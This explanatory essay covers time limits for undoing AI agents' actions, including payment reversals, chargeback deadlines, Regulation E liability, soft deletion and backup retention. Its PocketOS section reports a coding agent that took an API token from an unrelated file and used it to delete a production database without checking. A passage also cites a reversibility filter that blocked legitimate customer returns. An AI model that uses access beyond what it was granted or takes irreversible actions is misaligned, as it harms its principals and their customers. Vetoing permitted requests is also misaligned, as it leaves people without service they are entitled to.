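# Time Limits on Undoing the Actions of AI Agents

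## What a recovery window is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is ordinary software, such as a payment service, a file store or a mail program. In a tool call, the model writes a command (send this amount to this account) and the software executes it. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Some calls only look things up, while others change something outside the model. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use the word "agent" only for systems whose actions have such side effects. Agents can now spend money, for example. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a payment protocol that keeps records for use in disputes but does not help when an agent buys something its user did not approve.

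When an agent makes a mistake with one of these tools, its principal can often fix it, but only for a while. A recovery window is the period after an action during which a given way of recovering still works. Most actions have several windows, one for each way of recovering, and they close at different times.

### An invoice paid twice

Suppose a small company lets an agent pay its bills. On a Friday afternoon, the agent pays a supplier's $8,000 invoice, which the company had already paid earlier in the month. The supplier had sent the invoice again with the number in a new format, and the agent took it for a new bill. Double payments are common. *Duplicate payments*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, lists among their causes small differences in invoice numbers, suppliers recorded under two names, and second attempts after a confirmation failed to arrive. Software is prone to the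 last of these because, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, an error message does not prove that a call had no effect.

For the first few minutes, the payment is only an instruction waiting in the company's own system or at its bank. The agent can still cancel it so that no money moves. Canceling it is a reversal, a step that restores the state that existed before the action.

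Once the bank sends the money, the company can no longer cancel the payment. How soon that happens depends on the kind of payment. The bank can ask for the money back, but other people have to agree. By Monday the supplier may well have the $8,000, and the company's best course is then to ask for a refund or for credit against the next invoice. Either would be compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect it cannot erase. Stampli's *We just paid the same invoice twice*, a software vendor's guide for finance teams, lists the steps in the same order: confirm the duplicate, check whether the bank can still stop or recall the payment, and only then go to the supplier.

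Even if the supplier refunds the full amount, the company has still paid some bank fees, lost an hour of the bookkeeper's time and perhaps incurred a late charge on another bill it could not pay that week. The residue is the loss that remains after a successful recovery.

The State of Ohio's (2021) policy on duplicate payments by its agencies shows how slow recovery can be. An agency has 10 business days to establish whether a suspected duplicate is real. It may then take a refund, or a credit if it expects another invoice to set it against within the same fiscal year (the policy is looser for recurring bills). If the agency bills the supplier and has not been paid 45 days after the due date, by which time the supplier could have gone bankrupt, it should consult its lawyers and consider whether it must pass the debt to the Attorney General.

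The company can undo the payment with one command at ten past four on Friday. On Monday it can get the money back if the supplier cooperates, and by the summer it may need a lawyer to recover it.

Which of these answers applies depends first on the detection delay, the time from the action until someone, or the agent, notices that it was a mistake. The delay is a few minutes if the agent checks the ledger straight after paying, but nearly three days if the bookkeeper finds the duplicate on Monday morning. It also depends on the handling time, which is the time needed to carry out the recovery once someone has decided on it, perhaps a minute for a cancellation and two weeks for a refund. A window that is still open when the bookkeeper notices the error may close during the handling time.

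Two mistakes made by people, with no AI agent involved, show both delays. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it 90 minutes after it had gone through, according to Fortune (2025). The bank reversed the entry several hours after that, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*. The 90-minute detection delay and the several hours of handling time both fit within the recovery window because no money had left the bank.

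On the evening of Friday, 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb meant to hand out small cash prizes in won, but someone entered the unit as bitcoin. The exchange distributed 620,000 bitcoins, worth more than $40 billion, and blocked the recipients' accounts 35 minutes later. RTHK (2026), the Hong Kong broadcaster, counts those minutes from the error, in which case they include both the detection delay and the handling time. Financial News (2026), a Korean outlet, counts them from the discovery, which would make them handling time alone and leave the detection delay unknown. By the time the accounts were blocked, 86 users had sold 1,788 of the coins, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Bithumb announced the next day that it had recovered 99.7 per cent, so the freeze seems to have saved almost exactly the coins that nobody had yet sold. For the rest, staff contacted customers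 one by one and tried to persuade them to give the coins back. The error also left a residue of reimbursements to users, which Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, puts at about 2.5 billion won.

### Labels that leave out time

Research on agents mostly sorts actions into fixed classes. Zhai and colleagues classify creating a file as reversible, sending an email as compensable (a correction can follow) and a "settled financial transaction" as irreversible. They treat the mix of classes in a task as known before the agent starts. *Task-State Governance* (2026) likewise classifies a wrong notification as compensable, since a cancellation message can follow. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for several agents working on shared data, instead puts external mail and payments among the operations that cannot be reversed "at any cost".

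The disagreement about mail is mostly about wording, since a correction compensates for a message but does not reverse it. The labels for payments have a more serious gap because they leave out timing. Zhai and colleagues' example is a "settled" payment, which implies that whether a payment can be reversed depends on when someone tries. An hour earlier, before it settled, someone could have cancelled the same payment. Treating every payment as final is a sensible precaution before the agent pays but a bad guide afterwards, because an agent that works from the label "irreversible" has no reason to try to cancel a payment before it settles.

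*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea of a recovery window. It describes a system that scores how reversible an action is before the agent takes it. In one category, "bounded reversibility", an action counts as reversible only if a stated condition holds at that moment, and otherwise scores zero. The score doesn't measure how long the condition will continue to hold, which an agent would need to know after a mistake.

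### How windows close

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever acted must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The paper uses these conditions to classify a call in advance, and its experiments do not cover expiring copies or changing permissions. But any of the conditions can hold at first and fail later, which helps explain why recovery windows exist. In the case of the invoice, the second condition fails when the bank sends the money, because the company then needs other people's consent, and the third fails when the supplier receives the money.

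Some recovery windows close at a set time. The Ohio agency can take a credit only until the fiscal year ends, and many file stores permanently erase deleted files after a fixed number of days. In such cases, the agent can know the deadline at the time it acts.

Other windows end with a closing event that has no set date, such as the recipient reading the message or the customer selling the coin. *CoAgent* describes a system in which a tool, before it changes anything, saves whatever it would need to reverse the change. The system deletes that material once the session commits, meaning that it makes its changes final. A closing event may come within seconds or never, and the agent may have no way to tell that it has happened.

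A recovery window can also close gradually, as other people build on the change. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited. If nobody else had changed the file, restoring a saved copy worked in all four versions of the test. If another writer had since changed a different paragraph, restoring the copy still brought back the original text but also erased that writer's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's. When the later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged, so a person had to resolve the conflict by hand.

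This kind of damage is easy to overlook. In one of the same authors' database tests, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the row. Microsoft likewise warns software designers that restoring the original state can overwrite changes others have made in the meantime.

Database researchers studied this problem decades before there were AI agents. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking a long job into short steps, with compensating steps to run if the job failed partway. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) considered changes that the system accepts as valid but that people later recognise as mistakes, after other transactions have relied on them. For example, when a customer returns goods to a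 shop, the sale may already have triggered a restocking order and added the customer to a mailing list. Whether the shop should also cancel the order depends on its policy and can't be determined from a record of the earlier state. The longer the customer keeps the goods, the more such questions are likely to arise.

### Two hard cases

If an agent deletes a file and the only backup is a copy that a nightly job overwrites at 2 a.m., the recovery window closes when the job overwrites that copy. The schedule only predicts when this will happen. If the job crashes that night, the old copy survives for another day. The case still belongs with the set times, because what matters in practice is whether the agent could have worked out the expected closing time when it acted, and here it could.

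The example also shows that the length of the recovery window for deleting a file depends on when the deletion happens. Deleting the file at ten past two leaves almost 24 hours to recover it, while deleting it at ten to two leaves ten minutes. If someone had added a page since the last backup, that page never had a recovery window, even though the rest of the file did, because no other copy of the page existed.

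A message that has been delivered but not read is harder to classify. By Waghmare and Sufi's third condition, it is too late for exact restoration because an outsider has received the content. Their scheme classes intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can still delete the stored message. But suppose the agent emails a customer the wrong price at midnight and withdraws the message before the customer wakes up. The customer never learns the price, and it is hard to say what the principal has lost.

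*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo "at the level of consequence", which seems right here. The consequence that matters with the price is that the customer knows it, so the window closes when the customer reads the message. With a password sent to a stranger, it is safer to treat the window as closed on delivery, since the stranger's software may copy the message before anyone reads it. Delivery is also the better default when the agent cannot tell whether anyone has read the message. This is often the case, and a glance at a preview on a locked phone, for example, may leave no trace. Many mail and chat services also limit how long a message can be withdrawn, and the window then closes at that limit or when the message is read, whichever comes first.

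### Length, harm and difficulty

A serious mistake can have a longer recovery window than a trivial one. Citigroup's $81 trillion was still recoverable hours later, while some of the drafts lost in Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests could not be recovered at all by the routes they tried. They typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor, which supports formatting, did not come back in any of the three.

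The size of a payment affects how soon people look into a possible mistake, which changes the detection delay but not the recovery window. Ohio's budget office, for example, copies an agency's chief fiscal officer on notices of suspected duplicate payments of $10,000 or more. For a suspected duplicate of $8,000, it would at first notify only the agency's ordinary contact.

Treating actions as harmful because they are hard to reverse can block legitimate requests. In a simulation of customer service, Kang and colleagues let their system veto any change that scored too low on reversibility. In the retail tasks, it mostly vetoed returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may legitimately request. With the model gpt-oss-120B, the average score on these tasks dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues consider the refusals a plausible explanation for such losses, but nobody labelled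 the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of mistaken vetoes is unknown.

The difficulty of a repair is separate from the time available for it. Cancelling the $8,000 payment takes one command but may be possible for less than an hour. Asking for a refund remains possible for months, but somebody has to write letters and chase replies. Compensation is also an action that needs its own permissions and can fail in its own ways. For example, the supplier may send the refund to an account that the company has closed. The Block's *Bithumb turns to legal action to recover lost bitcoin* (2026) reports that two months after Bithumb's error, most recipients had returned their coins voluntarily, but some insisted that they owed nothing, and the exchange was asking a court to freeze the last seven coins.

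## Payments and the rising cost of reversing them

The company could pay its $8,000 invoice by card, bank transfer, wire or cryptocurrency. The payment method largely determines how long the company has to get the money back after a mistake. Card payments have the longest series of windows for doing so.

### A card payment, stage by stage

A card payment starts with an authorisation. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) explains that the supplier's bank asks the card network which bank issued the card. That bank, the issuer, then approves the amount and sets it aside. No money has moved yet. The supplier can void the payment until it claims the $8,000 in a later step, called capture.

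Only the supplier can void the authorisation, so the company or its agent has to reach someone there before the payment is captured. Some merchants capture within seconds, while others wait until they ship the goods. Mastercard gives merchants seven days from authorisation to capture most payments and 30 days for preauthorisations, according to ChargebackStop's *Mastercard Chargeback Guide*. A void usually costs the company nothing, though the hold may tie up $8,000 of its credit for a few days.

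After capture, the supplier can still send a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction. How long it will offer one depends mostly on its own policy. Many payment processors keep their fee when a merchant refunds a payment. A 3 per cent fee would be $240, which the supplier either absorbs or tries to deduct from the refund.

If the supplier refuses or doesn't answer, the company can ask the card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back through the card network without the supplier's consent. *Duplicate Processing or Paid by Other Means 12.6*, a guide from the dispute software maker Quavo, gives a limit of 120 calendar days from the processing date for duplicate payments on Visa cards. The rule covers both a transaction that was processed twice and a purchase that the cardholder had already paid for by other means. The agent's mistake fits the rule well if the first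 payment was a bank transfer. If the agent paid both times with the same card, the supplier could argue that these were two separate transactions. But Visa, in *Duplicate Processing, Condition 12.6.1*, asks merchants who contest such a claim to show that the payments were for different items or services, which this supplier can't do.

A chargeback can take months. On Mastercard's network, the merchant and the cardholder first have 72 hours to settle the matter, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*. The timeline in Elavon's *MasterCard Reason Codes*, a processor's guide for merchants, then allows 45 days for the merchant's side to reply, 45 for the cardholder's bank to press the claim, 30 for another reply and 10 for the bank to go to arbitration. These steps can take 130 days in total before an arbitrator looks at the case. The deadline for a chargeback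 applies only to opening the dispute, so a company that files on day 119 is in time even if the case ends the following year.

A company that disputes a payment mainly loses staff time and the supplier's goodwill. The supplier may also have to pay its processor a dispute fee, and Visa adds a charge of $4 or $8 per transaction when disputes exceed 0.5 or 0.7 per cent of a processing bank's business, according to SeamlessChex's *Visa Chargeback Rules*. Elavon advises merchants not to refund a customer once a chargeback has begun, presumably because they could lose the money twice. A company that files a chargeback too early may therefore lose the chance of a quicker refund from the supplier.

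After day 120, the company can only negotiate or sue. It usually has years to sue, but a lawyer's fees could use up much of an $8,000 claim.

### The same mistake by other means

Other ways of paying give the company less time to act without the supplier's agreement.

| How the company paid | How long it can recover the $8,000 without the supplier's consent | What it can try afterwards |
|---|---|---|
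| Visa card | 120 days from processing to open a dispute, which it may lose | Negotiation or a lawsuit |
| Bank transfer (ACH credit) | Five banking days from settlement, if the money is still in the supplier's account | A request that the supplier's bank can refuse |
| Wire | Until its bank accepts the order | A recall request that the supplier's bank can refuse |
| Instant payment | Until it sends the payment | A return request that the supplier's bank can refuse |
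| Cryptocurrency | Until it sends the payment | Asking the supplier |

The ACH network carries most ordinary transfers between US bank accounts, under rules written by an association called Nacha. The sender can reverse a transfer only for certain errors, including duplicates, wrong amounts and wrong recipients. Nacha explains that the reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement, so here the handling time counts toward the limit. If the Friday payment settles on Monday, the reversal must arrive by the following Monday.

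The sender must also issue the reversal within 24 hours of someone noticing the mistake, according to *ACH Reversals*, a guide from the payment company Increase. If the bookkeeper spots the duplicate on Tuesday morning, the company has until Wednesday morning, even though the longer deadline is the following Monday. It is unclear whether the 24 hours would start when an agent notices the mistake, so it is safer to assume that they would. An agent that finds its own mistake on Friday evening and doesn't mention it until Monday may already have missed the deadline.

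A reversal sent on time can still fail, because it is an ordinary transfer in the other direction. The recipient's bank has no obligation to process it and can return it if the account is short of funds, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). Stockman Bank's *Reversals* lists closed accounts as another reason for refusal. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021) describes a sender who made duplicate payments and tried to reverse one, but the reversal was returned for lack of funds. The sender could try again, but only within the same five banking days. A sender can therefore lose the chance to reverse a payment before the deadline if the recipient spends the money, which the sender can't see.

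After the five days, the company's bank can still ask for the money back for any reason. The supplier's bank must reply within ten banking days but doesn't have to agree, as Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* explains. The company's bank must also promise to cover any loss the supplier's bank suffers by complying.

The type of account matters more when the supplier pulls the money with an ACH debit. A bank can generally return an unauthorised debit from a consumer's account for 60 days after settlement, but it has only two banking days for most debits from business accounts. A company that reviews its bank statement once a month would miss the two-day deadline almost every time.

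Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, is the main law for wires and also covers commercial payment orders, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The sender can cancel an order if the bank has a reasonable chance to act before accepting it. After that, the bank has to agree. Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, Article 4A permits cancellation only in a few situations. A duplicate payment is one of them, but the supplier's bank must still consent.

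Instant payment systems such as FedNow, which the US Federal Reserve runs, settle payments in seconds at any hour, and the payments are then final. Any time to catch a mistake has to come before the payment, for example if the company's software holds it for an hour before release. In Britain, banks must reimburse many victims who send an instant transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000, and Which?'s *One year of the bank transfer fraud scheme* reports that victims got back 88 per cent of losses under the scheme. The scheme would not help the company in the example, because an honest supplier's duplicate invoice is not fraud.

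Payments in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency, are similar. The crypto company Coinbase designed a protocol called x402 so that agents could pay websites this way without a person's involvement. It settles payments at once and offers no reversals or chargebacks, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, but they typically act on a court order or a police request and are unlikely to do so over an invoice paid twice.

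### How recovery falls with delay

Official figures on recovering transfers mostly concern fraud. In 2025 the FBI pursued 3,900 cases in which victims had sent money to criminals. With the banks' help, it froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 per cent (FBI, *2025 IC3 Report*, 2026). For transfers within the United States, the share was 61 per cent (FBI, *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*). Subtracting the domestic cases from the total leaves about 52 per cent for transfers abroad.

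Neither set of figures separates early reports from late ones. The domestic rate has fallen since 2023, when the FBI froze 71 per cent of the money ($538 million of $758 million), but slower reporting may not explain the decline, because the FBI also saw more account takeovers in 2025, and a single takeover can involve 50 or more transfers to different accounts. The FBI's rates probably overstate an average victim's chances, because it pursues only cases that meet its criteria. According to Insurance Journal (2025), at least some of the money was recovered in only about a quarter of the fraudulent transfers that customers of the insurer Coalition reported in 2024.

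Officials agree that delay makes a wire harder to recover, but they disagree about how fast the chances fall. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, says it is most likely to recover a wire if the victim reports it to law enforcement within 72 hours. Matt O'Neill, a former Secret Service official, said in a webinar quoted in CertifID's *Wire transfer fraud recovery* that success rates typically fell to "the low single digits" after 24 hours. If that were true of FinCEN's cases, its 72-hour guidance would make little sense. O'Neill was speaking from experience and gave no data, while FinCEN runs a recovery programme but has not published rates by delay. Together, their statements support a steep fall over the first few days but don't establish how it is spread across those days. Coalition's *Funds Transfer Fraud* says the company lowers the share of the loss that a customer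 must bear if the customer reports the fraud within 72 hours.

Freezing money also doesn't guarantee that victims will get it back. Between January 2025 and April 2026, FinCEN helped stop $268.2 million and return $157.3 million, or 59 per cent of the amount stopped. In Malaysia, victims had got back only 13 per cent of the money authorities froze in January 2026, according to Newswav's *RM2.4b frozen in January as scam hotline proves critical*.

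These rates do not apply to an agent's duplicate payment. A thief tries to empty the receiving account before anyone notices, whereas a supplier that wants to keep its customer will often return the money even weeks later. But the company can't expect the FBI to freeze an innocent supplier's account. Even in a real fraud, $8,000 may be too little for some recovery processes. Old Republic Title's *Reporting it Within 72 Hours Gives You the Best Chance* gives a $50,000 minimum for the FBI's process for international wires, although the FBI asks victims to report losses of any size.

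### What a late report costs a consumer

For consumers, US law puts a price on delay. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits how much of an unauthorised transfer the customer has to bear. The limits in eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, which gives the text as of June 2026, depend on when the customer tells the bank:

- Within two business days of learning that a card or other means of access is lost or stolen, the customer bears at most $50.
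- After those two days, the customer bears at most $500. The amount above the first $50 can include only later transfers that the bank shows a prompt report would have prevented.
- If the customer has not reported an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, the customer also bears transfers made after the 60 days and before the report, without any cap. Again, the bank must show that a timely report would have prevented them.

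Suppose a woman learns on Monday that someone has stolen her debit card. The thief takes $300 that day and $8,000 on Friday. She loses at most $50 if she calls the bank on Tuesday, but she can lose $500 if she waits until the following Monday, with the bank bearing most of the rest.

Suppose she doesn't notice the theft. The bank sends the statement on 1 March, the 60 days end on 30 April, and the thief takes another $1,000 a week in May. She can lose all the money taken in May. The liability that summaries often call unlimited covers only transfers made after the 60 days, so reporting late does not make her liable for the original $8,000. The rule is therefore harshest when a loss repeats, as it would with a forgotten subscription.

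The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, says in its official interpretation that the customer's liability depends only on how promptly they report the loss or theft. Quavo notes that even writing a PIN on the card does not increase that liability. According to BankersOnline's *Reg E*, the two-day step applies only to a lost or stolen means of access, so it does not cover an unauthorised ACH debit made without one. Regulation E does not cover business accounts.

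### Whether an agent's mistake is unauthorised

These protections cover an agent's mistaken payment only if the payment was unauthorised. According to *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors*, a payment is legally unauthorised when someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Lawyers disagree about whether a payment by an agent that the consumer connected to the account can meet this definition.

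Goodwin's lawyers think the matter is largely settled in the banks' favour. Someone who gives another person a card or password is normally responsible for how that person uses it, even if they exceed their instructions, and Goodwin applies the same principle to software. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The consumer gave the agent access and a general task, so under current interpretations the payment may well count as authorised.

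The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, leaves open whether a consumer who connects an AI agent has given access to another person, as the exception for handing over access requires. If not, the bank would have to prove that the consumer authorised the payment, and the limits above would apply if it couldn't. Regulation E also requires banks to deal with "errors", which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, suggests that a bank might therefore be liable for an agent's mistake even if the consumer had authorised the agent.

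The weakness of the argument from errors is that the bank sent the amount the agent specified to the account it specified, so the mistake was in the instruction. For honest mistakes, Goodwin's reading seems stronger. It is less convincing if an attacker takes control of the agent, because the exception does not cover access obtained by fraud. The exception also stops applying once the consumer tells the bank that the agent's authority has ended. Telling the bank quickly may therefore protect the consumer from the agent's next payment, even if it can't recover the last one.

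For credit cards, a separate rule, Regulation Z, caps liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had apparent authority. Consumers can also dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some consumers to do this simply because they dislike what an agent bought, with the merchant usually bearing the loss.

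### What the payment protocols say about disputes

The agent payment protocols of 2025 and 2026 mostly control what an agent may spend and record what it did. FBT Gibbons describes three of them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses cryptographic signatures to identify the agent, the customer and the payment details, and rejects spending beyond the customer's limits. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from Stripe and OpenAI, issues a payment token that works for only one merchant and one total amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol requires signed records of what the customer wanted and what was in the cart.

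The duplicate invoice could pass all of these checks, because the supplier is genuine, the amount is within the limit, and the agent treats it as a new bill. The signed records would then help the supplier show that the company authorised the payment, but they do not give the company a new right to undo it.

Visa's rules for agent payments, added in April 2026, make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to TinyFish's newsletter article *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute category for agents' mistakes. Visa requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days, which is also how long a customer has to dispute a duplicate charge. If a customer files at the last moment, some of the evidence could disappear soon afterward.

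American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Elsewhere, a customer whose agent exceeds its instructions may have to make a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin expects courts to decide such claims case by case, based on the user's request and the records.

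The company that paid its invoice twice would gain little by calling the second payment "unauthorised". Regulation E does not protect its account, and under Article 4A even an unauthorised payment generally binds a business if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith. It would be more useful to call the payment a "duplicate", which is a valid reason for an ACH reversal and for a Visa dispute, whether or not the agent had permission to pay. An agent that reports the mistake should therefore say that it paid the same invoice twice, and give both payment references and the settlement date.

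## Deleted data and sent messages

Unlike money sent by bank transfer, a deleted file usually stays where it was for a while. Most large online services first mark the file as deleted and erase it later, a practice known as soft deletion.

### From the delete command to the last backup

Google Cloud (2024) describes four stages of data deletion. First, a customer, or an agent working for one, gives the command to delete. Google aims to mark the data for deletion within 24 hours, and a recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, depending on the service. Google then removes the data from its active systems, usually within about two months of the command. Finally, the remaining backup copies expire within six months.

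Customers can count on recovering deleted data only during the recovery period. Google keeps the backups for disasters such as the loss of a whole data centre, and each backup is a large snapshot of many customers' data. Google may also destroy the encryption key for the deleted data before the backup expires, which makes the remaining copy unreadable.

When an agent deletes a file in Google's Cloud Storage, the file disappears from ordinary listings and nobody can open or change it, according to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*. Anyone with the right permissions can still list deleted files and restore them. Google permanently deletes the file after seven days, unless the customer has chosen another period. Changing the period doesn't affect files that have already been deleted, so an agent that notices its mistake on day six can't gain time that way.

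Other services use the same method with different periods. The figures below come from Google Cloud, Microsoft's instructions for Azure storage, Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users* and GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*.

| What the agent deletes | How long someone can restore it | What can shorten or remove the window |
|---|---|---|
| A file in Google Cloud Storage | 7 days by default, up to 90 | The customer has switched soft deletion off, or someone deletes the whole project |
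| A file in Azure blob storage | 1 to 365 days, as the customer chooses | The customer has not switched soft deletion on |
| A file in an organisation's Google Drive | 30 days in the trash, then 25 days with an administrator's help | Someone empties the trash |
| A code repository on GitHub | 90 days | Linked copies of the repository still exist |

An agent can shorten the time available to recover a deleted file by emptying the trash. If it moves a Drive file to the trash on 1 March, the user can restore the file until the end of the month, and an administrator can recover it until about 25 April. If the agent also empties the trash on 1 March, the user can no longer restore the file, and the administrator's 25 days to recover it end on 26 March.

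GitHub, where programmers store and share code, makes an exception for deleted repositories that still have forks, which are copies linked to the original. Their owners can't restore them alone and have to ask GitHub's support staff, who help only paying customers. According to the version of GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository* for companies that run the software on their own servers, a deleted repository can take up to an hour to become available for restoration, so an agent that failed to restore one after five minutes would be wrong to conclude that the code was lost. Restoration does not bring back team permissions or the files attached to releases.

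When backups expire on a schedule, recovery becomes less precise before it becomes impossible. The hosting company Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days, according to its *Backups*. Suppose a customer uses all three schedules and an agent corrupts a table. If someone notices within a few days, the last good backup is at most a day older than the mistake. After two weeks, it may be a week older. After two months, it may be a month older, and the changes from that month would be missing.

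### One command with different windows

The wording of a delete command may not show whether anyone can undo it. In S3, a storage service run by Amazon's cloud company AWS, customers can turn on versioning, which keeps earlier versions of each file. According to AWS's *DeleteObject*, the ordinary delete command permanently removes a file if versioning is off. If versioning is on, the same command only places a "delete marker" on top of the file and keeps the earlier version. If the customer has suspended versioning, the command permanently removes any version saved during the suspension but keeps the older ones.

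An agent that looks up the file gets the error "404 Not Found" whether it was permanently deleted or is only hidden by a marker. The agent can tell the difference by listing all versions and looking for the marker, as AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* explains. To get the file back, the agent deletes the marker by running the delete command again with the marker's version number. If it gives the file's version number by mistake, it permanently deletes the version it was trying to save.

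Another setting determines how long the old version lasts. AWS recommends a rule that permanently deletes old versions, for example 30 days after a newer one replaces them. Without such a rule, they stay until somebody removes them. The window for undoing the same command can therefore be zero, 30 days or unlimited, and an agent can find out which by reading the bucket's settings before it deletes anything.

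### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the time limit for undoing a deletion on Railway depended on which of its interfaces received the command. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. It kept its production database, which its customers relied on, on a Railway volume (a virtual disk). An agent deleted that volume on Friday, 24 April.

The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, gives the fullest account of the first day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its credentials did not match, it looked for an API token, a password that lets software send commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also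 allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent then sent the command `volumeDelete`, and the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command.

Railway would have kept the volume for 48 hours if someone had deleted it in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the API, the interface for software, deleted volumes immediately with no undo.

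Railway's staff already knew about the difference. Eleven days earlier, a customer had used the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the wrong one, according to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard.

Crane wrote publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that this should not have been possible, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation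 emails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service kept billing them.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Cooper told ABC News that his team needed 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Leib places the recovery one day after the incident, but Crane wrote on Saturday that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", so PocketOS was without its current data for about two days. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) shows Crane's announcement of the recovery dated Monday, 27 April, perhaps because of a time difference.

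The detection delay was ten minutes at most. Nearly all the harm came during the handling time, only half an hour of which was technical work. Railway had a copy throughout, but Crane had no way to reach it and did not know it existed.

It is not clear which copy Railway used. Crane believed the volume's backups were deleted with it, and Railway's documentation still includes the warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site. If so, the employee who called the deletion of 13 April permanent may have been describing what Railway offered its customers rather than what it was able to do. Nobody in that thread mentions the disaster backups. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, which may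 have helped to get a different answer. Asking a provider for help is worthwhile even when its documentation rules out recovery, but no one should plan on such a favour.

By Tuesday, 28 April, Railway had changed the API so that it also waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, and had delayed the deletion of backups. An employee confirmed the change to a customer who had asked about it after reading Crane's post (sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). On 5 May, another customer accidentally deleted a production volume and asked for help within minutes. Railway's support bot pointed to an emailed link that would restore the volume within 48 hours (*Postgres DB Recovery*, 2026).

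### Mistaking the state of a deleted volume

The longer window also led to mistakes, because a volume awaiting deletion can look as though nobody has deleted it. In August 2026 a customer tried to remove an unused volume, and the API returned `volumeDelete: true`. The volume still appeared in the list, so the customer assumed that the command had failed and tried several other ways to delete it. The first attempt had worked, but Railway was holding the volume for 48 hours. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon later pointed out that if a message had mentioned the 48 hours, the customer would not have needed to keep trying.

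This customer wanted the volume gone, so the confusion only wasted time. But an agent that had deleted the wrong volume could see it still in the list, conclude that it had not been deleted, and let the 48 hours run out.

*Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes a team that deleted a development database in July 2026 and noticed the mistake in time to undo it. The team reattached the volume to a running service, and Railway's command-line tool reported success, but the data stayed inaccessible because Railway freezes a deleted volume during the 48 hours before erasing it. Only a link that Railway had emailed to the workspace's administrators could cancel the deletion, and the team learned this from the support bot after the data was gone.

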